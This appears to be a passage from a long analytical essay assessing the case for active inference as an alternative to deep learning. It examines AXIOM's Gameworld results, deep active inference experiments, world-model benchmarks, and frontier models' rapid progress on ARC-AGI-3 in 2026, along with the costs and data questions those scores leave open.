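Two more variants suggest that the structure of the model matters a great deal. When Heins and colleagues switched off the merging of components, the total fell from 712 to 371. Most of the loss came in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely and has to apply what it learns in one place to others. When they instead fixed the distance at which objects count as interacting, so that AXIOM didn't have to learn it, the total rose to 935. This variant required tuning for individual games, so part of the gain reflects human knowledge.

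The contribution of Bayesian updating is harder to isolate. AXIOM revises its beliefs once per frame, without storing old frames to retrain on, which helps explain its fast updates. But Heins and colleagues did not test the same object model with ordinary neural network training, or give DreamerV3 the same built-in objects. Either experiment would show how much of AXIOM's data efficiency comes from the Bayesian method.

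*Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, 2023) reports a more serious problem with the information term. Champion built an agent whose neural networks learn the generative model, and tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of choosing actions. An agent that minimised expected free energy did worse than a reward-driven one because it kept choosing to move down. It learned to predict the results of that action very well but gathered too little data on the others.

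A working information term should have led the agent to try the actions it knew least about. In the two-armed maze, the designer supplies all the probabilities, so the agent can calculate exactly how informative the cue is. Champion's agent had to estimate how informative its actions were using networks that were still learning, and it settled into the predictable routine that curiosity is meant to prevent. Champion concluded that the right form of epistemic value for deep active inference remained an open question. Namjoshi's claim that curiosity follows from the equation therefore depends on how well an agent can compute the equation.

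### Do generative models explain the efficiency?

Namjoshi tentatively suggests that active inference is efficient because it uses a generative model, which captures the causes behind the data, whereas deep networks are usually discriminative. DreamerV3 is a useful test of this explanation because it is a deep learning system with a generative model. It learns to predict its future observations and rewards without human labels. If generative modelling were enough, DreamerV3 should have learned the Gameworld games much faster than BBF, but its total was 21 and BBF's was 15.

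Generative world models also have mixed results on Atari 100k, a more established benchmark. An agent has 100,000 interactions, or roughly two hours of play, to learn each of 26 Atari games (*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, 2025). *NASDAQ* (2026) compares DreamerV3, which uses a generative world model, with four agents that learn action values without planning in an imagined world. DreamerV3 scores 398 on Bank Heist, against 180 for the best of the four, but only 10 on Breakout, where the best of the four scores 18.

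An agent can also play well with a poor world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports a test in which researchers froze the world model that DreamerV3 had learned and obtained a policy from it. The policy scored below the original agent in 23 of 26 Atari games, including Boxing, where it scored −0.7 and the agent scored 82.7. Learning to predict a game evidently doesn't guarantee a model good enough to plan with.

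AXIOM's model also falls short of capturing causes. Halfway through training, Heins and colleagues changed the colour of every object. AXIOM's performance often dropped for a while, because it classified familiar objects as new ones and had to relearn how they moved. A model that had captured the causes of motion would not have been affected by the change. BBF was not affected, but Heins and colleagues suspect that it had learned too little by then for its performance to drop much.

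The same experiment provides good evidence for another of Namjoshi's claims, that explicit models let people add their own knowledge. AXIOM stores colour and shape as separate quantities with a clear meaning, so the researchers could make it ignore colour when recognising objects. With this correction, the colour change no longer hurt performance in Explode, where the player catches falling bombs. The correction didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where some rewarding and harmful objects have the same shape. DreamerV3 has no labelled quantity for colour that a person could switch off.

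*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes object-based models as easier to interpret and better at handling new combinations of objects. But they assume that a scene divides cleanly into separate things, and the computation needed to model every pair of objects grows with the square of the number of objects. AXIOM avoids much of this computation by modelling only each object's interaction with its nearest neighbour. This works for a ball and a paddle, but would poorly describe a crowded scene in which several things act on an object at once.

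### Standard benchmarks and independent tests

No one appears to have published an independent replication of AXIOM or a score for it on Atari 100k. Heins and colleagues left Atari and Minecraft to future work and said that an agent for such games should discover its basic assumptions from data. Researchers have tested other learned world models on Atari 100k, including IRIS, STORM and DIAMOND, and *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds an exploration method to DreamerV3 and STORM. AXIOM's lead over its 2025 baselines may therefore not hold against newer agents, even on its own games.

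A group at the University of Glasgow has begun to test active inference in less simplified settings. Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) note in *JAXbounce* that researchers still usually run active inference agents in small worlds with a limited number of distinct states. Earlier agents for games like Pong played on grids of 5 by 6 or 8 by 4 squares. In JAXbounce, an agent moves a bat to meet a falling ball, and positions and speeds vary continuously.

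The test provides little evidence about learning speed, because Kaul and colleagues gave the active inference agent the equations of motion and did not test a reinforcement learning agent. Their baseline was a formula that calculates where the ball will land. The active inference agent performed better than the formula when its observations were very noisy, provided that it considered enough plans and looked far enough ahead.

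They left the information term out of most experiments because an agent that knows how its world works has little to explore. In one demonstration, they included the term and added friction whose strength the agent did not know. The agent's estimate started at 0.25 and moved towards the true value of 0.35. But they did not run the same agent without the term, so the correction may have come from ordinary belief updating.

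The game was harder to play from images. In the most difficult scenario, an agent that received the images through a pretrained neural network caught 83% of the balls when the picture was 16 pixels wide, and 33% when it was 64 pixels wide, even without added noise. Planning also took a lot of computation. An agent that compares 300 plans of 100 steps at each of 150 moments makes about 4.5 million predictions to play two and a half seconds of the game. Kaul and colleagues hope to reduce the computation by sampling plans more cleverly and by using amortised inference.

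## What released systems have shown since he made the case

In February 2024, Namjoshi told Hidden Layers that active inference was "not there yet". That October, he told Machine Learning Street Talk that it was about to challenge the way people do deep learning. Since then, deep learning systems have mastered a test of exploring an unfamiliar world, modelling it and planning within it, all abilities he associates with active inference.

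### A game without instructions

The test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and the later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

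The games draw only on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To rule out lucky wins, the Foundation ran a random player for a million steps and required that it complete no levels beyond the tutorial.

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline from people who were also seeing the game for the first time, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that an earlier preview ranked agents by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. In the released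 version, by contrast, an agent that tries everything will score badly even if it eventually wins.

In theory, this suits an active inference agent well. Its epistemic value would lead it to test the keys whose effects it was least sure of and plan with the model it built from the results. In an interview on VERSES's website, Friston described a conversation with François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, as "a meeting of minds". Namjoshi's two main interviews predate the benchmark.

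The games also expose a gap in the method, because an active inference agent needs prior preferences and no designer can write them here. Finding out what counts as winning is part of the task. AXIOM received points as it played, but an agent in ARC-AGI-3 gets no running score. It would have to form its own goals, which Namjoshi expects only of the "true" active inference agents that he says the field is moving towards.

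### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

People can solve all the games. The best AI model scored 0.51% at the launch in March. Later that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 were still below 1%, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported. Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
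| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. OpenAI had argued for this change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

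Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher September score to the software around the model. That is a good reason not to quote 99.9% by itself, but the adapted setup is arguably better for a comparison with active inference. An active inference agent carries its beliefs from one observation to the next as part of the method, and no one would test it by wiping them after every move. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike.

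### Exploration without expected free energy

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. To do that, an agent has to choose informative moves, work out the rules from a few results and then stop exploring, so deep learning systems can evidently explore efficiently too.

How Astra came to explore so well is less clear. Marcus (2026) complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders know little about how the system works. Its training may have rewarded something like information gain, or Astra may have learned to explore by imitating human problem-solving and practising on other tasks. The result therefore doesn't count against Namjoshi's account of where curiosity comes from in an active inference agent, but it does remove a practical reason to switch to one. Researchers have also started recording people thinking aloud as they play, to compare with the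 models' attempts (*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 2026).

According to ARC Prize, Astra also wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Namjoshi counts doing this as a strength of active inference. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" but added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported that users were finding faults in the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

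Zeng and colleagues had already required explicit modelling in their system, Schema. A language model decides which parts of the screen are objects and which properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to plan. In July, Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without any change to the models' weights. Some of that score came from using the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. But the same generation of models scored in single figures on the standard setup, so the method clearly helped.

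Schema's procedure closely resembles the structure learning that Namjoshi hopes for, and he could fairly argue that these systems succeed by doing what active inference recommends. But they do it with large neural networks and ordinary program code, and neither Zeng and colleagues nor ARC Prize present their results as active inference. If explicit models are what matters, engineers can now get them without adopting the rest of the theory.

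The models are also only partly open to inspection. A person can read the program that Schema writes or the notes that Astra keeps. But Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% because the adapted setup preserves reasoning that ARC Prize describes as opaque. In a small active inference model, a designer can see every variable that affects a decision.

### What the scores leave open about data and compute

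ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions an agent takes in the game, not how long it reasons between moves or what it learned beforehand. A high score therefore shows that a model needs little data from a new game, but it doesn't measure how much data its developers needed to make the model.

Like the animals in Namjoshi's remark about evolution, a language model starts its first game with the results of a huge amount of earlier training. AXIOM started with only a few built-in assumptions about objects. A fair comparison requires deciding how much of the language model's training to count. Without that decision, the ARC-AGI-3 scores can neither confirm nor refute his claim that active inference needs less data.

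Some of the earlier training may also have been very close to the test. The Foundation believes this happened with its previous benchmarks, in which a player works out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colours, such as 3 for green, although the instructions had not mentioned them. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation built each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, and it keeps the games used for official scores private. This makes memorisation harder, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of other games without instructions.

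The cost of a run roughly indicates how much compute it used. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000 on the standard setup and about $19,000 on the adapted one. More reasoning made the runs cheaper. At medium effort on the standard setup, the run cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6%, because the model made more moves and each one required another call to it. These figures exclude training. At these prices, Namjoshi's long-term bet on efficiency is still worth making, since a method that reached similar scores for a few dollars would be valuable.

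Active inference also has competition on efficiency. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the grids in ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each, which they calculate is over 5,000 times cheaper than 2025 entries with similar scores. Combined with that year's winning neural network, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The program is not active inference, though it keeps a range of possible answers, much as a Bayesian method would. Its results support Namjoshi's general view that explicit models can save computation and that hybrids are promising, but it trails far behind the 2026 winner, which scored 91.25% on the contest's private puzzles.

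Small neural networks are improving too. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Namjoshi compared active inference with large, expensive networks, but it also has to outperform small ones.

### The search for an active inference entry

ARC Prize also ran contests for open-source systems that work offline. These would suit a method whose main promise is efficiency, because entrants cannot use a company's largest model. Across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, and no one won the $700,000 grand prize. Some entrants may have used active inference, but Faisal names no such system among the winners.

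The commercial record is also modest. Noumenal Labs has its vegetation project, and VERSES has AXIOM, whose published lead was measured on the company's own benchmark. In the VERSES interview, Friston said he was impressed by the company's results on tests of machine learning and physical intelligence. The interview presents the next step as getting outsiders to notice the programs and imagine other uses for them, which suggests that VERSES does not yet have many satisfied customers.

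Namjoshi has worked most directly on software and teaching. His *Talks and Podcasts* page lists a symposium talk on making active inference tools easier to use, but Kaul and colleagues noted that small, simple test worlds were still the norm in 2026. His textbook has since given newcomers the single entry point he thought they lacked, and it has a weekly reading group. The book is a gain for the field, though a reading group shows that people are interested in the theory, not that they use it in products.

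### The bitter lesson

Green asked Namjoshi whether deep learning might be the better route to AI even if the brain uses active inference, just as jets fly without flapping their wings. Namjoshi replied that the brain has already solved human-like intelligence, so engineers should copy what it does well.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, warned against this approach in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but the programs stopped improving, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook them. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

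His argument applies most strongly to active inference models that people write by hand. AXIOM shows the short-term gain he described, since its score rose when its makers held constant one of the quantities it normally learns. The argument applies less to the theory's general parts, because minimising free energy is a way of learning, comparing plans is a form of search, and neither requires a person to name the variables. Namjoshi's best reply is therefore structure learning, but Noumenal acknowledged in a March 2025 post that using active inference at scale involves a trade-off between explainability and learning from data.

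Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic, has made one of the best-known empirical cases for scaling. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), he and his colleagues found that language models' prediction error falls smoothly as model size, data and computation increase. Larger models also needed fewer examples to reach the same error. Namjoshi expects data efficiency to come from a better kind of model, but Kaplan's result suggests that some of it comes from size alone. A larger model still takes more computation per example, so the result doesn't resolve Namjoshi's concern about cost.

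Critics of scaling have also had to adjust, because companies have overcome a limitation the critics described, and did so without giving up deep learning. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, stated that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, reasoning models also had limited ability to cope with new domains. Within six months of the ARC-AGI-3 launch, a reasoning model was playing unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. Chollet may still be right about pretraining alone, because these models also reason at length while they play.

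Sutton criticizes language models for learning mainly from human text and not continuing to learn from their own experience once in use. Namjoshi also considers continual learning important. When his interviewer at Machine Learning Street Talk observed that most machine learning systems train once and then stop, he answered that active inference assumes a changing world and keeps updating its model as information arrives. They differ on the remedy, since Sutton wants agents that learn from reward.

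ARC-AGI-3 tests only part of continual learning. An agent has to learn within a game, which it can do by keeping notes, without changing its weights. It doesn't have to remember what it learned months later or combine it with thousands of other experiences. Continual learning over long periods may therefore now be a better opportunity for active inference than exploration, although AXIOM's experiments covered only single games.

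Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, questions whether the two approaches are rivals. In *Predictive Minds* (2023), he and two colleagues argued that language models already fit the active inference framework in most respects, because they predict their inputs and their outputs affect the world. The models mainly lacked a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results, and Kulveit expected developers to add one. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has such a loop, at least within a game. On this view, the success of language models could support the theory, but it would do little to support Namjoshi's forecast that a different way of building agents would challenge deep learning.

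### Is it still 2006?

Namjoshi compared active inference in 2024 to deep learning around 2006. Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition about six years later, so on the same timetable active inference would have until about 2030 to produce one. The field has promising papers, better teaching material and a few companies, which are some of the signs he described. Nothing since 2024 rules out his comparison.

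The comparison with deep learning in 2006 is a weak basis for a forecast, because many research programmes had interesting ideas then and people remember deep learning because it succeeded. Active inference also has a harder target. It has to overtake a method that went from under 1% to 100% on a new benchmark in eight months and has far more money and many more researchers behind it. Namjoshi's remaining argument is that efficiency will decide the matter in the long term, and the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest offers a way to test this. If an active inference agent approached Tufa Labs's 72.56% with much less training data and computation, that would be the first strong evidence for his bet from a benchmark that supporters of active inference did not design.
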